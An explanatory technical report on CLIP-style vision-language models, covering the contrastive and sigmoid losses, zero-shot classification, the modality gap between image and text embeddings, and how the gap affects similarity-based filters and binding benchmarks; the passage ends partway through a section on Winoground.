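# CLIP and Image–Text Alignment: Interpreting and Controlling Contrastive Vision-Language Models

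## What is CLIP, and why does it matter for safety?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that each picture's vector would lie closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of other captions. A program can then compare any picture with any sentence, which lets people search a photo collection by typing a description, or sort pictures into categories that nobody had in mind during training.

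Researchers call the vectors embeddings and the space that contains them the shared space. They usually measure how close two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which equals their inner product when both have length one. This similarity score ranges from −1 to 1. Other groups have since trained encoder pairs, such as Google's SigLIP, in much the same way, and the term "CLIP-style model" covers them all.

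The word "alignment" has two meanings in this field. In computer vision, it means the match between the embeddings of an image and a text with the same content. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) uses it this way when it describes keeping one training step from harming "image-text alignment", and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) calls the first stage of a chat model's training "vision-language alignment". In AI safety, "alignment" refers to whether an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. Even if a model matched pictures of weapons to descriptions of weapons perfectly, a system built on it could still behave badly. This report uses "image–text alignment" for the match between embeddings and "safety training" for training that makes a language model refuse harmful requests.

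### The training data and the contrastive loss

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI built CLIP. The researchers drew up 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and gathered up to 20,000 image–text pairs for each from public sources on the internet, for a total of 400 million pairs. The only supervision was the text people had already put next to the images, with no labels added for training.

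CLIP's developers first trained a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) with 63 million parameters to predict each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the 1,000 object categories in ImageNet, a standard test, three times more slowly than a much simpler model that ignored word order. Training became another four times more efficient when they replaced word prediction with the easier task of working out which caption, as a whole, belongs to which picture. This approach is called "contrastive" because the networks learn from the contrast between right and wrong pairings.

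Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, and OpenAI used $N = 32{,}768$. The two encoders produce an embedding for every picture and every caption, and the program computes the cosine for every possible combination, more than a billion of them, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length one. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

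$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{s\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption when choosing among all $N$ captions for picture $i$. The right-hand fraction is the probability of the correct picture for caption $i$. Each fraction comes from the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Researchers call the loss symmetric because it counts both directions equally.

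The number $s$ is a multiplier that the model learns along with its other weights. Its inverse, $1/s$, is the temperature. The loss would not work without it, because cosines only range from −1 to 1. With $s = 1$, even a model that gave the right caption a cosine of 1 and each of the 32,767 others a cosine of −1 would assign the right caption a probability of only about 0.0002. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, which makes $s$ about 14, and capped $s$ at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. In *Sparse CLIP*, a preprint on a CLIP variant whose embeddings are mostly zeros, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found in small-scale experiments that setting the cap to 20 substantially reduced zero-shot accuracy.

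A large multiplier turns a small difference in cosine into a confident label. If a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.25 with "a photo of a wolf", then at $s = 100$ the softmax gives the dog caption a probability of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 0.993. At the multiplier used at the start of training, the probability would be about 0.67. Because the softmax depends only on the differences between cosines, cosines of 0.10 and 0.05 would also give 0.993 at $s = 100$, even if neither caption fitted the picture. The probability also depends on which captions are offered. Adding a third caption with a cosine of 0.28 to the original two would lower the probability of "dog" to 0.88.

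The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong for a given picture. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) call this assumption noisy and imperfect in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*. If two pictures of golden retrievers land in one batch, training pushes each picture away from the other's caption, even though that caption describes it well. The score estimates whether a text and a picture appeared together on the web, which is only a proxy for whether the text describes the picture accurately.

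### Zero-shot classification

A CLIP-style model can label pictures without any training on those labels. For example, it can sort photos of pets into beagles, boxers and Siamese cats.

1. They write one sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a boxer, a type of pet."
2. The text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, which they scale to length one and store.
3. The image encoder turns the photo into an embedding, scaled in the same way.
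4. A program computes the cosine between the photo and each stored sentence, multiplies it by $s$ and applies the softmax.
5. The class whose sentence has the highest score becomes the label.

Radford and colleagues point out that the result is an ordinary linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Developers can change the categories by rewriting the sentences. Writing "a photo of a weapon" is enough to make a rough weapon detector, which is why developers also use the similarity score as a safety monitor.

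CLIP's accuracy depends a good deal on how the class names are worded. A name alone can be ambiguous. "Boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has "crane" classes for both the bird and the machine. Putting the class name into the template "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name without any change to the image encoder. Averaging the text embeddings from 80 different templates, again with the same image encoder, added another 3.5 points.

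With these aids, the best CLIP model of 2021 labelled 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly. That matched ResNet-50, an older image network trained on 1.28 million hand-labelled examples. The previous zero-shot attempt, from 2017, had reached 11.5%. Radford and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison of methods, since CLIP had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the computing power. Zero-shot CLIP beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50's features on 16 of 27 datasets. It did badly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, counting objects, recognising German traffic signs and judging the distance to the nearest car.

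Another of their comparisons matters more for controlling the model with words. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled examples instead of sentences, and on most datasets these classifiers scored 10 to 25 points higher than the zero-shot method. The image embeddings therefore held information that the class descriptions failed to pick out. Part of the gap may come from clumsy descriptions and part from a real mismatch between the image and text embeddings, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

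### SigLIP and the later models

The softmax loss has a practical drawback, since each probability depends on every other score in its row or column of the batch. When the batch is spread over many chips, they all have to exchange their embeddings and hold a huge table of scores in memory. Zhai and colleagues replaced the choice among $N$ captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(s\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

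Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other combination, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $b$ is a second learned number, the bias. Training starts with $s = 10$ and $b = -10$, which gives a combination with a cosine of zero a probability of about 0.00005 of being a real pair. In a batch of 32,768, real pairs make up about 0.00003 of all combinations, so the model starts near the right base rate and does not spend its first steps correcting many false matches.

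In their experiments, the sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the softmax loss with batches below 16,000 pairs, and the difference shrank as batches grew. They trained one version with a million pairs per batch, but found that increasing the batch size beyond around 32,000 helped little.

SigLIP's loss treats each image–caption pair separately, so in principle an image can score low with every candidate caption. But the preprint *BiCLIP* (2026) explains that people who classify images with SigLIP typically put its scores through a softmax over the candidate classes. This cancels SigLIP's bias term, so the resulting probabilities show only how well each caption fits compared with the others.

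SigLIP 2, which Google DeepMind released in February 2025, keeps the sigmoid loss and adds other training tasks. During training, a third network, which is not included in the release, learns to write captions from the image encoder's output and to locate the regions that a phrase describes. In the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learns to represent part of a picture consistently with the whole and to reconstruct the features of hidden patches. The training data contained 10 billion images with texts in 109 languages. The figures below, in per cent, are from Tschannen and colleagues' comparison of the generations, for image encoders of the same size and resolution.

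| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, zero-shot | COCO: right image ranked first for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 68.3 | 55.3 | 33.1 |
| SigLIP (2023) | 76.2 | 70.7 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | 78.2 | 73.6 | 52.1 |

The training data changed along with the loss, so the gains can't be attributed to the sigmoid loss alone. When Zhai and colleagues held the data fixed and varied only the loss, the sigmoid loss still performed better, but its advantage was much smaller at large batch sizes.

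Meta's Perception Encoder (April 2025) went back to contrastive training alone, with more careful tuning and more video data. According to *Perception Encoder* (2025), this was enough to produce features that work well for labelling, answering questions about documents and estimating depth, but the best of these features are in the network's intermediate layers. The final embedding, the only one that training compares with text, contains only part of what the encoder has computed.

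### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, and most later work examines one of them, the vision transformer (ViT). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a way to run a language-model architecture on images with few changes. In a name such as ViT-L/14, L stands for large and 14 is the width of each image patch in pixels.

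ViT-L/14 divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The network also adds a class token to the sequence, an extra vector that starts out the same for every image. The network's layers update this token with information from the patches, and it becomes the image embedding at the end.

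The 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part moves information between positions through 16 attention heads. For every position, each head computes weights over all positions, which sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. The MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at each position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

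Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed why the running sum is so useful for studying CLIP. Write $a^l$ and $m^l$ for what the attention and MLP parts of layer $l$ add to the class token, $z^0$ for the token's starting value, and $P$ for the final linear map into the shared space. Leaving aside a normalisation step, which they treat separately, the image embedding before scaling is

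$$x = P z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P a^l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P m^l$$

Each term in this sum is a vector in the shared space, so its inner product with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" measures how far that layer moved the image's embedding towards the description. The attention terms split further by head and position, which gives 24 × 16 × 257 contributions for ViT-L/14, or about 99,000. The method captures only direct effects. A layer that adds nothing dog-like itself may still produce information that a later layer uses, but that effect is counted in the later layer's term.

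SigLIP 2 has no class token. It forms its embedding with a final attention step that pools all the patch vectors, so an analysis built around the class token needs some adaptation to apply to the encoders now in wide use.

### Where these encoders are in use

Most people encounter CLIP-style models as part of a larger system, such as a vision-language chat model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text. These chat models usually consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that joins them. LLaVA-1.5, an early open example, used CLIP's ViT-L/14 as its image encoder (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Developers have since moved to SigLIP. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared frozen encoders, which are not trained any further, and chose SigLIP mainly because it handled text in pictures better. SigLIP scored 31.3 on a test of questions about documents, while CLIP scored 24.9.

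Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight chat models with up to 235 billion parameters, uses an image encoder that starts from the official SigLIP 2 weights. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* specifies the 400-million-parameter version by default and a 300-million-parameter one for the two smallest models. Qwen3-VL replaces SigLIP 2's text encoder with a Qwen3 language model. An October 2026 preprint, *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, ranks combinations of vision encoders and language models, and the top nine all use SigLIP 2 variants.

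Image generators have also used CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion, from 2022, passes the user's prompt through this encoder and generates a picture from the resulting vectors.

This arrangement may not last. In the November 2026 preprint *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues write that most multimodal models still use a pretrained vision encoder, but they list recent exceptions. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and 2026 models from the Gemma team and Thinking Machines Lab have no separate encoder. In the preprint's own experiments, which used backbones of at most 6.4 billion parameters and held data and total computing power equal, an encoder trained from scratch did as well at answering questions about images as one with contrastive pretraining. Removing the encoder made the answers worse. The researchers trained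 all their encoders themselves, so the result is better evidence about contrastive pretraining in general than about SigLIP 2.

A second preprint, *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), provides similar evidence. It builds a document-reading model with a single encoder for images and speech, initialized from the weights of a text-only language model. This encoder came within 0.4 points of a combination of SigLIP 2 and a pretrained speech encoder on a general average, and beat it at reading text in images. Contrastive pretraining looks like a common and convenient starting point for a chat model's vision, but probably not a necessary one.

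### Why safety researchers study them

A researcher who finds an interesting direction in the activations of an image-only network has to guess its meaning from the images that trigger it. A CLIP-style model also has a text encoder whose outputs share a space with the image encoder's, so the researcher can search for sentences that match the direction. Gandelsman and colleagues built their method on this property. Safety researchers can use it to describe in words what a vision system has learned, including things its developers never meant to teach it. These descriptions are only as good as the model's image–text alignment, and a direction that has no good English description will still get the closest available one.

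CLIP also matters for safety because developers reuse encoders, so a flaw in a popular one may affect every product built on it. Because the weights are public, both auditors and attackers can look for the flaw without access to the finished product. How much of it carries over depends on what the developer does next. The Qwen Team further trained the SigLIP 2 encoder by itself, then jointly with the language model on roughly two trillion tokens, which could remove an inherited weakness or leave it in place. An encoder that stays frozen keeps any flaws it had. Brown and colleagues list Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Meta released in August 2026, among the models that freeze a pretrained encoder.

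The hardest question is how to control CLIP. An operator might write a list of forbidden descriptions and block any image that scores too high against them. A researcher might subtract the embedding of a harmless sentence from that of a harmful one and try to remove that direction from image embeddings. Both methods assume that a direction found with text means the same thing for images, but there are reasons to doubt this. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. This is known as the modality gap, and *BiCLIP* reports it in both CLIP and SigLIP. Qin and colleagues also cite a study by Papadimitriou and colleagues that broke CLIP's embeddings down into a large dictionary of learned features and found that most responded only to images or only to text. A filter or edit that relies on a text-only feature would have no effect on the corresponding images.

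## How closely do image and text vectors match?

In a trained CLIP model, a photo's embedding lies closer to its own caption than to most other captions, but even the right caption is a long way off because of the modality gap. Researchers usually measure this separation by the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

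The length of $g$ would be close to zero if images and texts shared one region, and it can't exceed 2 because every embedding has length one. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured a length of 0.82 for CLIP on 5,000 captioned photos from COCO, a standard test collection. They found the same kind of separation in contrastive models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

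The contrastive loss leaves room for such a gap, because it stays the same when every image–caption cosine falls by the same amount.

The distance between means is a crude measure, since two sets of points can have nearly the same mean and still not overlap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, therefore also trained a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the two sets overlap, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them completely. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), a preprint that covers six models including SigLIP 2, adds the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other.

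### Three explanations for the gap

Liang and colleagues found that the gap begins before training. A deep network's outputs tend to bunch in a narrow cone. In CLIP's vision transformer, pairs of COCO images had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and in its text transformer, pairs of captions averaged 0.51. Vectors spread evenly over a sphere would average zero. Untrained networks bunch their outputs even more tightly. In a ResNet with random weights, pairs of images averaged 0.99, and random noise as input also produced a cone. The non-linear steps between layers seem to cause this bunching, since networks without them showed little of it. Initialising the same network 25 times produced 25 different cones, so the outputs of two encoders with separate random weights start in different cones.

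A second explanation for the gap is the contrastive loss. Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other by hand and recomputed the loss at each step. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap closed. At higher temperatures this rise disappeared, and fine-tuning CLIP at a temperature of 0.1 or 1 closed the gap or greatly reduced it. Fahim and colleagues proposed the name "contrastive gap" because they think any pair of encoders trained with this loss will develop one. The loss compares each picture only with captions, not with other pictures, so it doesn't directly stop the image embeddings from clustering in a small region. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned a 128-dimensional version of CLIP with extra loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together, the distance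 between the image and text means was 0.08, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary loss.

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap between image and text vectors to the training data, in which captions contain much less information than images. The image encoder can't predict whether the caption of a beach photo will mention the dog, the weather or the colour of the towel, so it can't produce a vector that matches the caption's exactly. Once the encoder has matched what it can, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing wrong pairs apart. Every wrong pair consists of an image and a text, so this pushes images away from texts.

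To test this, they generated images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour, and changed only how many of these properties the captions named. The gap shrank as the captions named more properties and closed when they named all of them, even though the two encoders' vectors had started in separate cones. On CC12M, a large set of web images with captions, cutting the captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap.

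They also took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on quarter-length ones, which make the right answer less certain. A model can become less confident by raising its temperature or by moving its embeddings. When they froze the temperature, the gap widened much more. Part of the gap may therefore come from embeddings moving in ways that lower the model's confidence on pairs it can't match well.

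### Training without a gap at the start

These explanations differ on whether a gap should appear when encoders start training without one. If separate cones were the only cause, none should. To test this, Liang and colleagues rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, and Fahim and colleagues replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder and shifted its outputs onto those of the first. Schrodi and colleagues gave two image encoders identical starting weights, as did Mager, Nassar and Hansen in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, a July 2026 preprint that repeats the training at 14 temperatures.

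| Experiment | Training pairs | Distance at start | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | COCO photos and captions | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues | The same image twice | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same image twice | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same image twice, with one copy randomly cropped half the time | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two separately distorted views of a digit | About 0 | 0.75 |
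| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two separately distorted views of a digit | About 0 | 0.07 |

Separate cones don't fully explain the gap, since a gap appeared without them, but they do seem to affect its size. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 in a model with the usual random start, well above the 0.75 reached by the model that started without a gap.

The contrastive loss alone can produce a gap between the two encoders' outputs, but only a small one when the pairs match perfectly. In Fahim and colleagues' run, the distance was 0.06, although a linear classifier could still separate them with 100% accuracy. Random cropping, which makes one image contain less than the other, more than quadrupled the distance. This supports the explanation that incomplete captions contribute to the gap. Mager and colleagues' result does not isolate the effect of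 the loss, because their two views of each digit differed in rotation, crop and noise, so each contained details that the other encoder could not predict.

I think these results are consistent with each other. A large gap seems to require a low temperature and pairs that the encoders can't match exactly, and separate cones at the start of training make it larger. The evidence comes from small datasets and short training runs, so it is still unclear how much each factor contributes in a model trained on billions of pairs.

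Mager and colleagues explain why the temperature matters so much. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.50 with its own caption and 0.60 with a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.01, this mistake produces a loss of about 10. If training moves the cosines to 0.29 and 0.30, the wrong caption still has the higher cosine, but the loss falls to about 1.3. As long as some mistakes are unavoidable, training can lower the loss by making all the cosines similar. For a given picture, the captions then form a tight cluster some distance away.

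Theorists still disagree about why the gap remains after training. In *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove that the gap vanishes at the minimum of the loss, even if each set of embeddings is confined to a cone. It remains only if images and texts have collapsed into different lower-dimensional subspaces, so they conclude that this collapse is the cause. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) respond to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their simulations, points that began in two tight, distant clusters with equal spread in every direction still ended up with a gap. Training first flattened each cluster along the line between them, after which the forces along that line cancelled out and the gap stayed. This accounts well for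 why an initial gap survives training, but it can't explain a gap that grows from zero.

### Does a smaller gap make a better model?

The evidence is mixed on whether removing the gap improves a model. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 pretrained models and found that those with larger gaps did slightly better, if anything. They attribute this to other differences, such as model size, and saw signs of the opposite relation after controlling for those differences. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that changes in the gap did not follow the rise and fall in zero-shot accuracy as the text encoders grew. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, also a September 2026 preprint, is about cases in which a correction shrinks the gap without improving predictions.

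When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, the effect of reducing the distance between image and text vectors on accuracy depended on the method. With the ordinary loss, CLIP ended with a distance of 0.88 and labelled 51.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Raising the temperature to 0.70 reduced the distance to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 15.5%. They then tried a modified loss that swaps some pictures and captions between the two sides of the comparison, so that some of the wrong pairs consist of two pictures or two texts. Swapping 1% reduced the distance to 0.12 and raised accuracy to 54.0%. Swapping half reduced the distance to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 46.3%.

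The best size for the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors depends on the task. Liang and colleagues shifted the vectors without retraining the model. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%, while widening it helped slightly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 also reduced the share of face photos that CLIP labelled as criminals or animals in every racial group they tested.

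### One direction holds most of the difference

Sharma and Saxena offer an explanation for these conflicting results in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, a September 2026 preprint. They studied 23 combinations of five CLIP and SigLIP encoders with classification and retrieval datasets. For each combination, they pooled the image and text embeddings from half of the data and found the direction $v$ along which the pooled embeddings vary most. On the other half, the gap vector's component along $v$ accounted for between 94.4% and 99.9% of its squared length.

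The direction of the difference between the image and text means, $v$, nearly coincided with the main direction of variation in the whole cloud, as expected if the distance between the two groups is large compared with the spread inside each. That the difference lies along a single direction is not itself a finding, because the difference between any two means is one vector. The direction was stable, with a cosine of at least 0.998 between the estimates from the two halves of the data. An embedding's position along $v$ was enough to tell images from texts without error, while random directions did no better than chance.

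The percentage also describes only the means. After the researchers subtracted each group's full mean, the image and text distributions still differed in 21 of the 23 combinations.

To see what the direction does to a similarity score, write $\beta_x$ and $\beta_t$ for the coordinates of an image and a text along $v$, and $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ for what is left of each embedding. The score splits exactly into two parts:

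$$x\cdot t = x_\perp\cdot t_\perp + \beta_x\beta_t$$

Images lie on one side and texts on the other, so the product $\beta_x\beta_t$ is typically negative and lowers the score. If it lowered all scores equally, it wouldn't matter. But individual embeddings differ from their group's average. With $\beta_x=\bar\beta_{\text{img}}+r_x$ and $\beta_t=\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+r_t$, the product becomes

$$\beta_x\beta_t=\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}+\bar\beta_{\text{img}}r_t+\bar\beta_{\text{txt}}r_x+r_xr_t$$

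The first term is the same for every image–text pair. The second depends only on the text, the third only on the image, and the last on both. When a program ranks captions for one picture, the first and third terms are constant, so only the second and last can affect the order.

### Four ways to remove the gap

Researchers have used "gap removal" for several operations that delete different things. Sharma and Saxena compare four of them:

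- Offset subtraction takes the group's average coordinate along $v$ away from each embedding, so individual differences along $v$ survive.
- Projection deletes each embedding's whole coordinate along $v$, which leaves the embeddings shorter than one.
- Projection with rescaling does the same and then stretches each embedding back to length one.
- Full centring subtracts the group's entire mean vector, including the small part outside $v$, and then rescales.

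They tested each on zero-shot classification and two kinds of retrieval. Standard retrieval ranks only texts for an image, or only images for a text. Mixed retrieval ranks images and texts together in one list. The table gives the average change from the unmodified embeddings. It reports standard retrieval in points of mean recall, the share of correct items found among the top results. For mixed retrieval it uses NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant items are nearer the top of the first ten results.

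| Operation | Classification accuracy (points) | Standard retrieval (points) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset subtraction | −2.06 | −6.9 | +0.132 |
| Projection | −2.13 | −7.1 | +0.135 |
| Projection with rescaling | −9.14 | −14.3 | +0.122 |
| Full centring | +2.47 | −1.4 | +0.169 |

**Classification.** Sharma and Saxena subtract the offset from the image and leave the class descriptions alone. The new score for class $c$ is

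$$(x-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}v)\cdot t_c = x\cdot t_c-\bar\beta_{\text{img}}\beta_{t_c}$$

Each class gets a fixed bonus or penalty that doesn't depend on the image. In an invented example, the mean image coordinate is 0.60, and the descriptions of two classes have coordinates of −0.50 and −0.54. Subtracting the offset adds 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300 to the first class's score and 0.60 × 0.54 = 0.324 to the second's, so the second class gains 0.024 on the first. An image that scored 0.27 and 0.25 before now scores 0.570 and 0.574, which changes its label. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the probability of the first class drops from 0.88 to 0.40.

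In the experiments, subtracting the offset changed 27% of predictions but lowered average accuracy only from 60.7% to 58.7%. Predictions went from right to wrong on 7.8% of examples and from wrong to right on 5.8%. The remaining changes replaced one wrong label with another.

Full centring also gives each class a fixed adjustment, but a more complete one. Before rescaling, it subtracts the class description's average score over all images, which penalises descriptions that score well with every image. Offset subtraction removes only the part of that average that lies along $v$. This difference probably explains why full centring helps and offset subtraction harms, though the explanation is based on the algebra, not a separate experiment.

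It also matters whether the image or the text vectors are moved. Adding the same vector to every class description's embedding changes all the scores for a given image equally, so the label stays the same. Chowers and colleagues use a version of this, moving the text vectors towards the image vectors at right angles to the directions in which the texts differ from one another. In their tests, this left accuracy unchanged and made the predictions less sensitive to adding noise to the embeddings or storing them with less precision.

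In standard retrieval, rescaling causes most of the extra damage. A caption with a larger coordinate along $v$ is shorter after projection, so rescaling it to length one inflates its score more. If the two class descriptions from the example are competing captions for an image with a coordinate of exactly 0.60, they score 0.570 and 0.574 after projection. Their lengths are then 0.866 and 0.842, and after rescaling their cosines with the image are 0.823 and 0.852. The second caption's lead has grown from 0.004 to 0.030, although neither caption's meaning has changed.

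Sharma and Saxena recovered most of the lost recall by multiplying each candidate's score by a power of its remaining length. Across 16 set-ups, mean recall was 0.851 at first, 0.707 after projection with rescaling, and 0.844 after the correction. They calculated the power from the geometry of the embeddings, and their values closely matched the ranking of the best-fitting ones (rank correlation 0.93). Using the same power for every set-up worked almost as well, with a mean recall of 0.841.

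The gap harms mixed retrieval, where images and texts are ranked together. An image query with a coordinate of 0.60 gains 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 in similarity with a typical image and loses 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 with a typical text. A typical image therefore starts 0.66 ahead of the right caption. In a larger test with 48 settings, unmodified embeddings had an NDCG@10 of 0.0002. Projection raised it to 0.216 and full centring to 0.242, while deleting random directions had no effect.

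The starting value is so low because only the partner of the opposite type counted as correct. MixBench is a separate test. Its queries are text, and its documents can contain text, images or both. The unmodified score there was a more typical 0.454, and full centring raised it to 0.689.

The researchers also used the geometry of an encoder they had not studied before, an OpenCLIP model with a different architecture, to predict the operations' effects. They got the sign right for 10 of 12 effects, but only one of their seven predicted ranges contained the measured value. The theory is therefore much better at predicting whether an operation will help or harm a given task than at predicting the size of the effect.

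### What this means for thresholds and directions found in text

Sentences are easy to write and label, but a filter threshold chosen with sentences alone won't work well on pictures. Yi and colleagues show that in CLIP, similarities between two images or two texts are higher than those between an image and a text. Suppose, with the invented coordinates from above, that everything outside $v$ contributes 0.40 to a score. Two paraphrases with coordinates of −0.50 would score 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, while a picture that matched just as well would score 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. A filter with a threshold of 0.50 would therefore detect the paraphrase but not the picture.

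Subtracting one text embedding from another, say a harmless description from a harmful one, removes what they share, including most of the offset, though some can remain. The two class descriptions differ by 0.04 along $v$, so the direction from the second to the first would give an average image a score about 0.045 higher than an average text, whose coordinate along $v$ is −0.52, even if their content were the same. Refitting the threshold on images would fix this, because the shift is on average the same for all images.

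It would not fix a direction that points the wrong way. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of many descriptions that shared one property, such as "green", and subtracted the overall text average to get a direction for that property. They built a corresponding direction from images. For CLIP and SigLIP on two datasets, the text and image directions had cosines between 0.38 and 0.46. Unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so the two directions do agree, but far from completely. Adding the gap vector raised the cosines to between 0.86 and 0.90, but changed recognition of objects and attributes by no more than about a quarter of a point.

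Schrodi and colleagues also found that images and texts arrange the same classes differently. For each class, they ranked the other classes from nearest to farthest, once with image embeddings and once with text embeddings. In nine of ten comparisons, the two rankings put about half of all pairs of classes in a different order, as random rankings would. This measure counts distant classes as heavily as close ones, so it probably overstates the mismatch among nearest neighbours. Still, shifting every image embedding by the same vector cannot align two sets that are arranged differently.

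Text directions carry over to images to some extent. Fahim and colleagues added the difference between two text embeddings to an image embedding and checked whether the nearest image showed the intended change. CLIP fine-tuned with the ordinary loss scored 36.0 on this test, and the versions trained to spread their embeddings out scored just over 42. Researchers can reasonably try a text direction on images, but they need labelled images to check where it points and where to set the threshold.

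## Does a high similarity score mean the caption is true?

A high similarity score shows that a picture and a caption have content in common, but the caption can still be false. Suppose a photo shows a red car and a blue dog. The caption "a blue car and a red dog" is wrong, but it names the same objects and colours as the correct one. CLIP might give the true caption a score of 0.31, the false one 0.30 and "a bowl of soup" 0.12 (these scores are invented). A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would accept both the true caption and the false one.

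Keeping track of which property belongs to which object is called binding. Write $x$ for the photo's embedding and $t$ for a caption's. The model picks the true caption when the binding margin $M$ is above zero:

$$M = x\cdot t_{\text{true}} - x\cdot t_{\text{swapped}} = x\cdot(t_{\text{true}}-t_{\text{swapped}})$$

A bag-of-words text encoder, which ignores word order, would give both captions the same embedding, so $M$ would be zero for every photo, however good the image encoder was.

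CLIP comes close to behaving like a bag-of-words model. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025), it picked the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped 56% of the time for rendered coloured shapes and 50% for rendered animals. Guessing would give 50% on both. Tran and Rossetto (2025) found something similar with 190 video-search queries in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*. Cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns changed the results a great deal, while shuffling the remaining words had a smaller effect.

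### Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe

Three benchmarks test binding on real photos. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". For each example, a model earns the text score if it picks the right caption for both images, the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and the group score if it does both. A model that assigned random similarity scores would earn the text and image scores 25% of the time each, and the group score about 17% of the time.

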